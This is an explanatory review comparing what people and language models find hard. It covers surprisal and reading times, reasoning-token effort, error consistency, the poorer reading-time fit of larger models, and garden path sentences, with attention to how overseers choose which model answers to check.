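# Whether language models and people find the same things hard, and what that means for human oversight

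## How difficulty is measured in people and in language models

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Developers train these models on large collections of writing, and a chat assistant built on one writes its answer by drawing one word at a time from those probabilities. Psychologists have spent decades measuring which sentences and problems people find hard, and researchers now test language models on the same material and compare the results. Some do this to learn about human reading, but the comparison is also relevant to how a person should supervise a model whose answers are mostly right.

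Take an overseer who has forty of a model's answers to approve and time to check ten. Nothing marks the wrong ones, since a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. So the overseer falls back on a private sense of difficulty, passes the simple sum and looks hard at the awkward contract clause. That is a good plan if the model fails where a person would fail, and a poor one otherwise. (Assuming that it does is human projection.)

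Even within a single test, what people find hard can be only a partial guide to where a model will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and language models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more of the three human judgments got right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments missed. An overseer who checked only those 43 would find nearly three quarters of the answers correct. They would still be the best place to look if the model almost never failed on the other puzzles.

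### What researchers measure in people

The simplest measure is the share of people who fail an item. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), which compares simulated readers with real ones, expresses this as the mean success rate over everyone who answered the question, so a low number means a hard question. Comprehension accuracy is the same measure applied to questions about a sentence or passage. It is close to what an overseer cares about, which is whether the answer is right, but it doesn't measure effort. Two questions that everybody answers correctly get the same score even if one took ten times as long. Also, about half of the people who understood nothing will get a yes/no question right by guessing.

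Response time, measured from when the problem appears to when the person answers, captures some of that lost effort, but it also captures other things, such as the extra time it takes to read a longer problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.669 between item length and response time, so it analysed only the part of response time that length did not explain.

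Giving up makes time a less reliable measure of difficulty, and its effect is hard to remove. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles and found that, on the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones. Some failed attempts were long, but others were short and involved few moves. A short time can therefore mean either that the puzzle was easy or that the person could not see how to start.

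Researchers who study reading want a measurement of difficulty at every word. An easy way to get one is self-paced reading, in which the participant presses a key to reveal each word while the previous one disappears behind dashes, and a computer logs the time between presses. *The HeCz corpus*, a collection of reading data on Czech newspaper headlines, used this method because collecting that much data with eye tracking takes too long.

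Self-paced reading differs from ordinary reading because participants cannot skip a word or go back to one. *Predictability effects during reading comprehension* used both self-paced reading and eye tracking, and found that adding a second task that loaded memory appeared to shrink the effect of predictability in self-paced reading but not in eye tracking. Key-press times may therefore partly reflect the key pressing itself. Self-paced reading also produces spillover, where difficulty with one word shows up in the time for the next. The Maze task reduces spillover but is even less like ordinary reading. As *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) describes the procedure, participants see two words at each position and must choose the one that continues the sentence, which forces them to process each word fully before the next appears.

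Eye tracking leaves the whole sentence on the screen and records where the eyes rest and where they jump. It yields several measurements for each word, which self-paced reading combines into one number. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 424 people and analysed 368 of them. When readers' eyes moved on from a word, the researchers measured the time spent on it. When the eyes jumped back, they measured both the time spent on the word before jumping back and the total time until the eyes got past it, including rereading. They also measured how often the eyes jumped back.

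Both methods describe groups much better than individuals. In *Replicate Me if You Can* (Haller, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the same people read German texts in four sessions, two with each method. Readers who were more sensitive to long words in one session tended to be more sensitive to them in the next, but measures of sensitivity to unexpected words had low reliability. This matters for oversight because an overseer is one person rather than an average of several hundred. Overseers also work from a hunch about what would be hard, without recorded reading times.

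### Surprisal and the reading times it predicts

The most common measure on the model's side comes straight from its probabilities. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with probability 1/64 has 6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word that was certain has a surprisal of zero.

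Surprisal theory is the hypothesis that the time a word takes to process rises in proportion to its surprisal. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) introduced the idea using a small grammar whose rules had probabilities, most of them estimated from a sample of parsed text. At each word, the program added up the probability of every sentence structure still compatible with the words so far. A word's surprisal is the logarithm of the factor by which the word lowers this total, so it is high when the word rules out structures that together had most of the probability. Hale's main test case was the garden path sentence, whose opening suggests one structure and whose later words require another. In this account, readers consider all the structures from the start and eliminate them as they read, rather than choosing one and repairing it if it turns out to be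 wrong.

Levy (2007) derived the same formula in a different way in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, a manuscript that was published in 2008. Suppose a reader has many possible structures in mind, each with some probability, and the next word fits only a few of them, whose probabilities add up to 1/8. The reader drops the rest and multiplies the remaining probabilities by eight so that they add up to one. Levy measured the size of this revision by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because every remaining probability grows by the same factor, the relative entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, which is the surprisal of the word.

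To get a reading time out of this, researchers need a conversion from bits to milliseconds. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) states the prediction as a straight line:

predicted time = baseline + slope × surprisal

The baseline and slope have to be estimated from data. Timkey and colleagues estimated them from ordinary sentences in news and novels, allowing for each word's length, frequency and position, and then applied the fitted line to difficult sentences that they had not used in the fitting. If surprisal theory is right, the line should hold for those sentences too. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) quote a slope of roughly 2 milliseconds per bit for self-paced reading and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. At that slope, a word with probability 1/64 should take about 6 milliseconds longer to read than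 an equally long and common word with probability 1/8. Detecting an effect that small requires many readers.

On ordinary text, a straight line fits the relationship between surprisal and reading time well. The main rival theory holds that readers prepare for likely words in advance, so reading time should fall in proportion to a word's probability. The two theories make different predictions for unlikely words. A drop in probability from 1/8 to 1/64 adds 3 bits of surprisal, as does a drop from 1/64 to 1/512, so surprisal theory predicts the same slowdown for both. The rival predicts that the second slowdown will be only an eighth the size of the first. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, using more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, and the results favoured surprisal.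 *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) found that surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in every language, and that curved relationships did no better than a straight one.

Surprisal theory concerns the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe, so researchers use a language model's probabilities instead. An older substitute is the cloze task, in which people fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. This measures human guesses directly, but *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) points out that telling two unlikely words apart this way would take many millions of participants. So when a model's surprisal predicts the wrong reading time, the reason may be that difficulty depends on more than how unexpected a word is, or that the model expects different words from the ones people expect.

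A more mundane problem is that models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly tokens can line up with words. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a standard linguistic scheme splits it into "do" and "n't". Researchers have to combine tokens back into words, and they do it differently from paper to paper, so a word's surprisal depends partly on the method they use.

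Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, but it doesn't measure error, and for an overseer that is the bigger omission. A model can give a word a low probability and still correctly answer a question about the sentence.

### Accuracy and reasoning tokens

Accuracy measures difficulty for models much as it does for people, except that a researcher can put the same question to one model many times. Because the model's output is partly random, it may be right on some attempts and wrong on others, and the share of right attempts gives a graded score for a single item. But accuracy can't show which problems are harder when a model gets them all right. Wang had to leave out 168 arithmetic problems because the reasoning models solved practically all of them.

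A reasoning model generates working text before its answer, and researchers count the tokens in that text as a measure of effort. They count tokens rather than time the model, as they would a person, because running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, an account of one comparison of people and models. Token counts do seem to rise with difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) measured accuracy and average token count for each problem over many models and attempts, and the problems with lower accuracy drew longer outputs.

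Hu and Wang (2026) call the token count a "coarse proxy" in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. A model may reach the answer early and keep writing, so *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines an item's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening stretch of its reasoning from which it gives the correct answer.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked for effort inside the model. They sorted sampled answers to mathematics and science questions by length and found that longer ones were less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59 over eight model variants and four tests. Their alternative measure is the share of tokens on which the model's internal prediction settles only in roughly the last 15 per cent of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. This share had an average correlation of +0.69 with accuracy. The results are a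 good argument against reading length as a sign of useful work, but a weaker one against reading it as a sign of difficulty, because hard questions would produce long, wrong answers in any case.

Failed attempts are evidence against treating length as a simple measure of difficulty. On the visual puzzles where people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones, Wang found that the models, taken together, reasoned for longer when they failed. A long human response and a long model trace can both come from a hard puzzle but differ in what they imply about whether the answer is correct.

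### Order, direction and size

A difficulty profile is the set of scores that people or a model get on a group of items. Two profiles can match in one respect and differ in another.

| Question | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% |
| B | 60% | 95% |
| C | 30% | 90% |

The order of difficulty is the same for people and the model, with A easiest and C hardest. The size of the effect is very different, since people's scores fall by 60 points from A to C and the model's fall by 9. Direction is the weakest kind of match. It applies only to a pair, such as a difficult sentence and a plainer version of it, and means that the same member of the pair is harder for both people and the model. Models get the direction right but the size wrong for the garden path effect, which is the extra reading time when a sentence turns out to have an unexpected structure.

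Researchers usually compare the order of difficulty with a rank correlation, most often Spearman's, which replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It is 1 for the table, but would be 0.5 if the model had scored 95 on A and 99 on B. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses Spearman's correlation because it captures whether one item is harder than another and is unaffected by shifts in scale. For the same reason, it doesn't show how large the differences in scores are. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is little better at showing this, and is 0.998 for the table.

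If people and models rank question types in the same order of difficulty, human results can help an overseer choose which answers to check, but predicting the number of errors also requires similar failure rates. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions of each type, A, B and C, and makes 1, 5 and 10 errors respectively. An overseer with time to check one hundred answers would catch 10 of the 16 errors by checking all the C answers, compared with about 5 by checking a random hundred. Matching the order of difficulty alone nearly doubles the number of errors caught. But an overseer relying on human failure rates would expect 70 errors among the C answers and find only 10.

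Size is also the hardest of the three to test, because the measures come in different units. A slope in milliseconds per bit at least makes surprisal and reading time comparable. Studies that compare reasoning tokens with seconds generally report correlations, which show whether the two rise together but not whether difficulty increases as much for the model as for people.

Overall accuracy settles none of this. Imagine ten questions on which a person and a model each score 80 per cent, the person failing the first two and the model the last two. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of people with image-recognition networks, used a statistic for such cases, error consistency. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines it as the agreement between two systems on which items come out right or wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

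error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 68 per cent of items (both right on 64, both wrong on 4). The person and the model here agree on six questions out of ten, which gives a score of (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32, or −0.25. If they had failed the same two questions, the score would be 1. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), accuracy determines only a model's average, and which items it fails can vary independently of that. An overseer who rechecked only the two questions the person failed would catch neither of the model's mistakes.

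## Why better word prediction makes models less like human readers

A model can become more accurate without its errors becoming more like people's, and it can get better at predicting words while becoming less like human readers. From about 2022, studies of larger models found that those that predicted the next word better gave surprisals that matched reading times less closely, at least on ordinary text such as stories and newspaper articles. In earlier models, better prediction had gone with a closer match.

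These studies compare two numbers for each model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits. A model that averages 5 bits has a perplexity of 32, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Fit measures how well the model's surprisals predict reading times. Researchers first predict the time for each word from simple properties such as its length and position, then add surprisal and record how much the prediction improves. (The unit is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted formula gives to the observed times. It grows with the amount of data, so fits to different datasets are not comparable.)

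### How the relationship reversed

The older results came from small models. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, trace them to a 2018 study by Goodkind and Bicknell, which found that fit improved linearly as perplexity fell. That study used LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and models that count word sequences. Studies from 2020 and 2021 found the same trend with transformers, the type of network behind today's chat assistants.

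Oh and Schuler then tested 17 transformers from three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. The largest had 66 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The reading times came from the Natural Stories corpus, in which 181 people read ten stories by self-paced reading, and the Dundee corpus, which has eye-tracking data from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model fitted the reading times best and each larger one fitted them worse. Surprisal from the largest models still helped to predict reading times, but less than surprisal from the small ones.

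They traced part of the poorer fit to names, which people read more slowly than the models' surprisals predicted. This gap grew with model size. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern. On these words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, a bigger drop than on the text as a whole. People read some function words, such as "could" and "and", faster than predicted. Larger models' surprisals are lower overall, so the line fitted to the observed reading times is steeper, with more milliseconds per bit. Surprisal on function words hardly changes with model size, so the steeper line overestimates how long people take to read them.

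Oh and Schuler (2023) found the turning point in a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same text in the same order and saved copies along the way, so Oh and Schuler could test each model at many stages of training. Most fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when a model's size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse it fitted reading times.

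Oh and Schuler also trained much smaller models. Among these, fit improved with size up to a point and then declined. When they plotted fit against perplexity, models of different sizes fell along a single curve that rose and then dropped. This would reconcile the old results with the new ones, since the models in the older studies were probably still on the rising side.

The reversal does not appear in every dataset. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 Medium consistently beat GPT-2 Small on OneStop, a recent collection of English eye-tracking data. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained five models on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three kinds of text. The table shows how well three of these models fit the total time readers spent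 on each word. The fit is averaged over the later part of training.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model fit human readers best on the novel, but on the encyclopedia-style passages its fit was just over a quarter of the smallest model's. Genre is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison included only one novel, so the cause could be something else peculiar to that dataset.

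### Oh and Linzen's memory explanation

Oh and Linzen argue that large models fit worse because they predict words that people cannot. They attribute this to two kinds of memory.

The long-term kind is memory of the training text. Take the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." Many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it, so "Tupelo" is unexpected and should slow them down. A large model has had far more chances to learn it. By Oh and Linzen's figures, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Much of that text is factual, and models sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times. The model therefore gives "Tupelo" a low surprisal, which predicts that people will read it quickly. The same applies to idioms and famous documents.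 Overseers therefore can't assume that a fact is hard for a model to predict because it seems obscure to people; the model may predict it easily.

The evidence for this part of the argument is correlational, as Oh and Linzen acknowledge. Models underpredict reading times on names, and models with less training fit reading times better. Oh and Linzen also cite a study in which training a model on some biology and physics text improved its predictions of how experts in those subjects read, but training it on too much of that text made the predictions worse. All of this is consistent with memorised facts being the problem. However, the studies of names did not check which readers knew the relevant facts, and names may also be slow to read for reasons other than ignorance. Oh and Schuler's 2022 paper cites evidence that a name like "Elvis Presley" takes people longer to process than "a singer"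 because it brings up more associations, so a reader could fully expect "Presley" after "Elvis" and still read it slowly.

Models memorising the passages that researchers use to measure reading times does not seem to explain the reversal. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work found the same reversal after filtering those passages out of the training text.

People's short-term memory soon loses the exact wording of what they have read. A transformer keeps a representation of every word in its context, which can be many thousands of words long, and nothing in its design makes the early ones fade. Oh and Linzen give the example of a nineteenth-century Russian novel with many characters, in which a model can easily predict the return of a name that the reader has forgotten. They suggest that this difference in memory may explain why models underpredict garden path effects and make fewer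 agreement errors than people.

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested short-term memory by having 100 people and GPT-2 Small predict words in repeated passages. The passages were 40 to 100 words long and came from spoken stories. Participants saw each one two to four times in a row, one word at a time. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they typed the word they thought would come next. On one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy over the tested words fell from 0.87 at the first showing to 0.24 at the second and 0.05 at the third. People improved a little each time, whereas GPT-2 was nearly perfect after a single showing.

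The researchers traced the model's performance to particular attention heads, the components that control which earlier words influence a prediction. Some heads copy earlier text by finding the last place where the current word appeared and picking out the word that followed it. Oh and Linzen also cite Gruteke Klein and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, for evidence that people rereading a passage speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

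The results on repeated passages are good evidence that models have a memory for wording that people lack, but weaker evidence that this memory causes the poor fit to reading times on ordinary text, where few passages repeat. GPT-2 Small copied repeated passages almost perfectly, yet it fitted reading times better than any other GPT-2 model in Oh and Schuler's tests. So the ability to copy cannot by itself explain why larger models fit worse, though they may use it more.

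### Reading times and short word sequences

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, March 2026) proposes a rival explanation, that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics like those used by n-gram models. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting how often the word follows the previous n − 1 words in a large collection of text. With n = 1 it uses only the word's overall frequency, and with n = 2 it also uses the preceding word. A neural network learns these statistics early in training and more complicated patterns later, so its fit to reading times should peak early and then decline.

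Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and planning the eye movement to the next one takes at least 110 of those. Michaelov and Levy calculate that a reader starts planning to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after first looking at the word before it. The brain is then still producing the N400, an electrical response that occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears and that researchers associate with retrieving its meaning. The responses they associate with fitting the word into the sentence come later still. Michaelov and Levy argue that readers must therefore often move on before they have fully worked out what came before, but that they have had time to identify the previous word, which is the only context a two-word n-gram uses.

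To test the idea, Michaelov and Levy first correlated n-gram surprisals with reading times for 55 short English passages. Correlations were generally highest for single-word frequencies and two-word sequences, and fell as the sequences got longer. They then took copies of models from three families, saved during training, and measured how closely each copy's surprisals matched n-gram surprisals and reading times. The two matches rose and fell together over training, with a correlation as high as 0.993. For Pythia, the match with two- and three-word sequences peaked at around two billion tokens, where Oh and Schuler had found the best fit to reading times.

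A correlation of 0.993 is not conclusive, because anything else that peaked at the same stage of training would also track reading times closely. Zhu and colleagues found that their largest model's resemblance to three-word n-grams fell by 0.19 from its highest point on both the novel and the news reports over the course of training. Yet its fit to total reading time fell by 24 per cent on the news and only 3 per cent on the novel. Genre alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since one of Michaelov and Levy's English datasets was also a novel and followed the n-gram pattern.

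The n-gram and memory explanations both hold that large models use information that has little effect on human reading times, but they differ over why. In Oh and Linzen's account, the reader never knew the information or has forgotten it. If Michaelov and Levy are right, a reader might know where Elvis was born, but their eyes would still move on too soon for that knowledge to make much difference.

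Brain recordings give the n-gram explanation some support. Michaelov and Levy cite work in which better language models predicted the N400 better, but not reading times. If the better models were making predictions beyond human ability, we would expect them to match the N400 less well too. Oh and Linzen propose an experiment that could help settle the matter. Researchers would record people reading sentences about real people and places, then ask them which of the facts they already knew. If readers who knew about Tupelo read the word no faster than those who didn't, that would be strong evidence against the memory explanation.

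### Models with weaker memories

Restricting a model's memory to see whether its fit improves is a more direct test of the short-term memory argument. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, tested this by deleting most of the input. When GPT-2 XL could use only one preceding word instead of the whole sentence so far, its fit to the Dundee reading times rose by about a third. GPT-2 Small's fit rose by only a tenth, so the gap between the two almost disappeared. Fit also improved for all the models they tested on Japanese. The memory explanation predicts these results, but so does the n-gram explanation.

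Kuribayashi and colleagues gave models no context from outside the current sentence. Kajikawa and colleagues varied GPT-2's context from 1 token to 1,023, using four English datasets. In most cases they too found a small peak in fit at about two to four tokens. With more context, fit dipped and then rose again, and for longer texts it was highest with 500 to 1,000 tokens.

To test what the distant text contributed, they replaced people and things mentioned more than once with pronouns, so that the model could no longer tell who was who. This reduced the benefit of surprisal by 16.5 to 42.4 per cent, depending on the dataset and measure. Replacing those mentioned only once usually reduced it less. Readers apparently keep track of characters over hundreds of words, even though they forget the wording. This is hard to reconcile with a purely n-gram account of reading times, and it means that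 cutting off the context is a crude imitation of human forgetting.

A gentler method is a recency bias, which leaves all the words available but reduces the influence of distant ones. Vaidya and colleagues added one to the middle layer of GPT-2 where the copying began. The bias brought the model's accuracy on repeated passages closer to people's, but made its predictions on other text somewhat worse.

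Results for ordinary reading conflict. De Varda and Marelli (2024) reported that adding a recency bias to an already trained GPT-2 improved its fit. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tried the same bias on a small two-layer model and found no overall gain across six English datasets. They had more success with ALiBi, which reduces an earlier word's influence according to its distance, at a different rate in each attention head. Using ALiBi throughout training raised total fit from 2,149 to 2,553 and lowered perplexity. When every head had the same rate, the best total fit was 2,288. A mixture of rates may help because some heads can give more weight to nearby words while others retain information about people mentioned further back.

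Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, got the opposite result with a bias modelled on human forgetting. Their models retained the last few words perfectly and let earlier ones fade at a fixed rate. They trained these models on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts that a child might hear, and compared them with otherwise identical models whose memory did not fade. Fading memory made the models slightly better at predicting words and raised their scores on a grammar test by one to two percentage points. But it made them worse at predicting human reading times in both the Natural Stories and Dundee datasets.

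The models saw too little text for excessive training to be the reason. Memorisation of rare words does not explain it either. The errors were concentrated on those words, but too much memorisation would have made the models underpredict the time people spent on them, and that did not happen. Thamma and Heilbron suggest that the earlier improvements depended on how researchers had set the bias. De Varda and Marelli had tuned theirs to match reading times, and ALiBi's mixture of rates, some very slow, does not closely match human forgetting.

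This result poses a problem for Oh and Linzen's memory explanation, because it comes from giving models roughly the limitation they say is missing. But it may not hold for large models. Thamma and Heilbron's models were small enough that more training data still improved their fit, while the memory explanation is mainly about models well past the point where more data helps.

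## Garden path sentences and the slowdown that models underpredict

Surprisal predicts reading times fairly well on ordinary text, and researchers mostly argue over which models predict them best. It does worse on garden path sentences, which turn out to have a different structure from the one readers expect. Models correctly predict that people will slow down on these sentences, but the slowdown can be more than thirty times as large as predicted. Either the difficulty comes from something besides surprisal, or people find the crucial word far less expected than models do.

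### Three misleading constructions

Most of the evidence comes from three constructions. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) wrote 24 matched sets of sentences using these constructions. The sentences in each set share the word that reveals the true structure and the two words after it, such as "remained relatively calm", so these words cannot explain differences between the constructions.

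**Main verb or reduced relative.** In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most readers first take "fed" as the main verb and "the lamb" as the animal the girl is feeding. That reading leaves "remained" without a subject. The sentence only works if somebody served the girl lamb and she stayed calm. "Fed the lamb" is then a relative clause describing the girl, with "who was" left out, which linguists call a reduced relative. The unambiguous version restores those words: "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm."

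The sentence "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" has a **noun phrase or sentence complement** ambiguity. The reader first takes "the lamb" as the thing the girl found, but at "remained" it becomes the subject of a new clause. The sentence means that the girl found out the lamb stayed calm. Adding "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity.

**Noun phrase or no complement.** In the sentence "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", the lamb at first looks like the object of "attacked". But "remained" needs a subject and "the lamb" is the only candidate, so it must start the main clause, and "attacked" has no object. A comma after "attacked" prevents the misreading.

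Researchers measure the garden path effect by comparing reading times for the two versions at "remained" and usually, because of spillover, at the next two words.

### Converting bits into milliseconds

Simulations had already shown that the revealing word has higher surprisal in the ambiguous version, and some researchers had concluded that surprisal explained the garden path effect. In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) asked whether the difference in surprisal was large enough to account for the slowdown. An earlier study had found a 70-millisecond effect for sentences of the "attacked" type, and another had estimated that each bit of surprisal adds about 4 milliseconds. At that rate, the word would need 17.5 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous version, making it about 185,000 times less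 likely there.

To test this, they estimated how much each bit of surprisal slows reading in fillers, the ordinary sentences that reading experiments mix in with the difficult ones, and applied that rate to the garden path sentences. Their main model was an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. Each bit of its surprisal had no reliable effect on reading time for the word itself, but added 1.1 milliseconds to the next word and about 0.4 to each of the two after that, or roughly 2 milliseconds in all.

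At these rates, the model underpredicted the slowdown in all three constructions. The actual slowdown averaged 15 milliseconds per word in "found" sentences, 22 in "fed" sentences and 28 in "attacked" sentences. The model also got the order wrong, predicting a larger effect for "found" than for "attacked". The wrong order is harder to explain than the wrong size. Raising the rate above 2 milliseconds per bit would fix the size, but a rate high enough for the "found" sentences would still be too low for the "fed" ones.

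Training on Wikipedia's long sentences might have led the model to assign too much probability to complicated structures. So van Schijndel and Linzen trained a second model on soap opera dialogue, where sentences average nine words instead of 27, and its predictions were almost the same.

### The gap in 2,000 readers

Van Schijndel and Linzen had reading times from 224 people for two of the constructions and from 73 other people for the third. These were too few people to rank the constructions with confidence. Huang and colleagues collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, who each read all three constructions. Each person saw only four sentences of each type, so they had little chance to get used to any of them.

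Timkey, Dillon and Linzen give a simplified version of the calculation for the "fed" sentences. Over the revealing word and the two after it, GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version:

4 bits × 2 milliseconds per bit = 8 milliseconds

Garden path sentences slowed people down by over 300 milliseconds, nearly 40 times what the models predicted. At the predicted rate of about 2 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, a 300-millisecond slowdown would take 150 bits, which means a word about 10⁴⁵ times less likely.

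The effect was largest on the word after "remained", where people slowed by 202 milliseconds in "fed" sentences, 150 in "attacked" sentences and 64 in "found" sentences. GPT-2 predicted 7 milliseconds for the "fed" sentences, and its predictions for the three constructions were too close to rank. The LSTM did no better. When Huang and colleagues reanalysed the data using the logarithm of reading time, which reduces the influence of very slow responses, the human effects roughly halved, but the largest was still 27 times the prediction.

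The effect also varied a lot between individual sentences, ranging from 59 to 258 milliseconds among the "attacked" sentences. Surprisal explained a little over half of the explainable variation among "found" sentences and less among the others.

So the models correctly predict that garden path sentences are harder, but they get the order of difficulty wrong and greatly underpredict the slowdown. An overseer's own trouble reading a sentence is therefore a poor guide to how a model processed it. If a clause in a contract sends the overseer back to the beginning, the model probably gave some word in it a lower probability than it would have in a clearer version. But a difference of 4 bits is only a drop in probability such as from 1/8 to 1/128. It doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the clause, which researchers test by asking about the sentence's meaning.

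### Giving sentence structure more weight

One possible reason for the gap is that people give more weight to structure than models do, because people read to understand while models are trained only to predict words. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* by separating two reasons a word can be unexpected. In "the newfound microbes were", "microbes" is a rare word with an ordinary grammatical role. In "girls trying to save up", "trying" is a common word that introduces an uncommon structure. Ordinary surprisal is high for both words.

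They trained LSTMs to predict each word's supertag as well as the word itself. A supertag is a label that specifies how a word combines with its neighbours. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and a different one in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it takes an object. Since a reader may not know which supertag applies until later in the sentence, the measure adds up all the possibilities:

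syntactic surprisal = −log₂ Σ P(tag | words up to and including this one) × P(tag | words before this one)

If a word leaves no doubt about its tag, and the model had given that tag a probability of 1/16 beforehand, the syntactic surprisal is 4 bits, however rare the word is.

Arehalli and colleagues estimated separate rates for ordinary and syntactic surprisal from reading times on Huang and colleagues' fillers, so that structure could count for more if that fit the data better. Adding syntactic surprisal raised the predicted garden path effect by 2 to 4 milliseconds at the revealing word, depending on the construction, and by about 1 millisecond at the next word, where people slow down most. The improvement suggests that models give structure too little weight, but nearly all of the gap between the predicted and observed effects remained.

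### Limiting how many structures a model considers

A different explanation is that people can track fewer possible sentence structures at once than models can. "Remained" should then be more surprising to a reader who has dropped the correct structure than to a model that still has it available.

The argument depends on how surprisal combines parses, the possible structures of a sentence. The probability of the next word is the average of its probabilities under each parse, weighted by how likely the parse is. Suppose a reader of "The girl fed the lamb" thinks it 95 per cent likely that the girl is feeding the lamb and 5 per cent likely that someone served it to her. If "remained" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the first parse and 1 in 100 under the second, its overall probability is about 1 in 2,000, a surprisal of 11 bits. If the reader has already dropped the second parse, the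 probability falls to 1 in 100,000 and the surprisal rises to nearly 17 bits.

GPT-2 has no setting for how many parses it tracks, although there is evidence that transformers can track several at once. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the structure of a sentence along with its words. After each word, a search procedure keeps the most probable parses and discards the rest. The researchers varied the number kept from 1 to 1,000. So that the results would not depend on one model, they trained 20, using two collections of text and two strategies for building parses. They took the reading times from Huang and colleagues' experiment.

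Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted effect, which was largest with somewhere between two and ten parses, but keeping only one made it smallest. That one parse was usually a bad one in both versions of the sentence, so "remained" was about equally unexpected in both. No number of parses brought the predictions close to the human slowdown in any of the three constructions.

The results for ordinary sentences also counted against the hypothesis. The fit to reading times improved as the number of parses rose, levelling off at around 25. If people had a fixed limit on how many parses they could hold, the number that best predicted ordinary reading times should also have produced the largest garden path effects, but it did not.

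The search might still have failed to discard the right parse, so Timkey, Dillon and Linzen also removed it by hand. They took the 1,000 most probable parses of each ambiguous sentence, sorted them by interpretation, and calculated surprisal using only those with the wrong interpretation. In the "fed" sentences, for example, every remaining parse had the girl feeding the lamb. This gives the largest effect that forgetting the right structure could produce. They also ran a version in which the right parse was always available. The predicted effect was larger without the right parse, but far too small in both versions.

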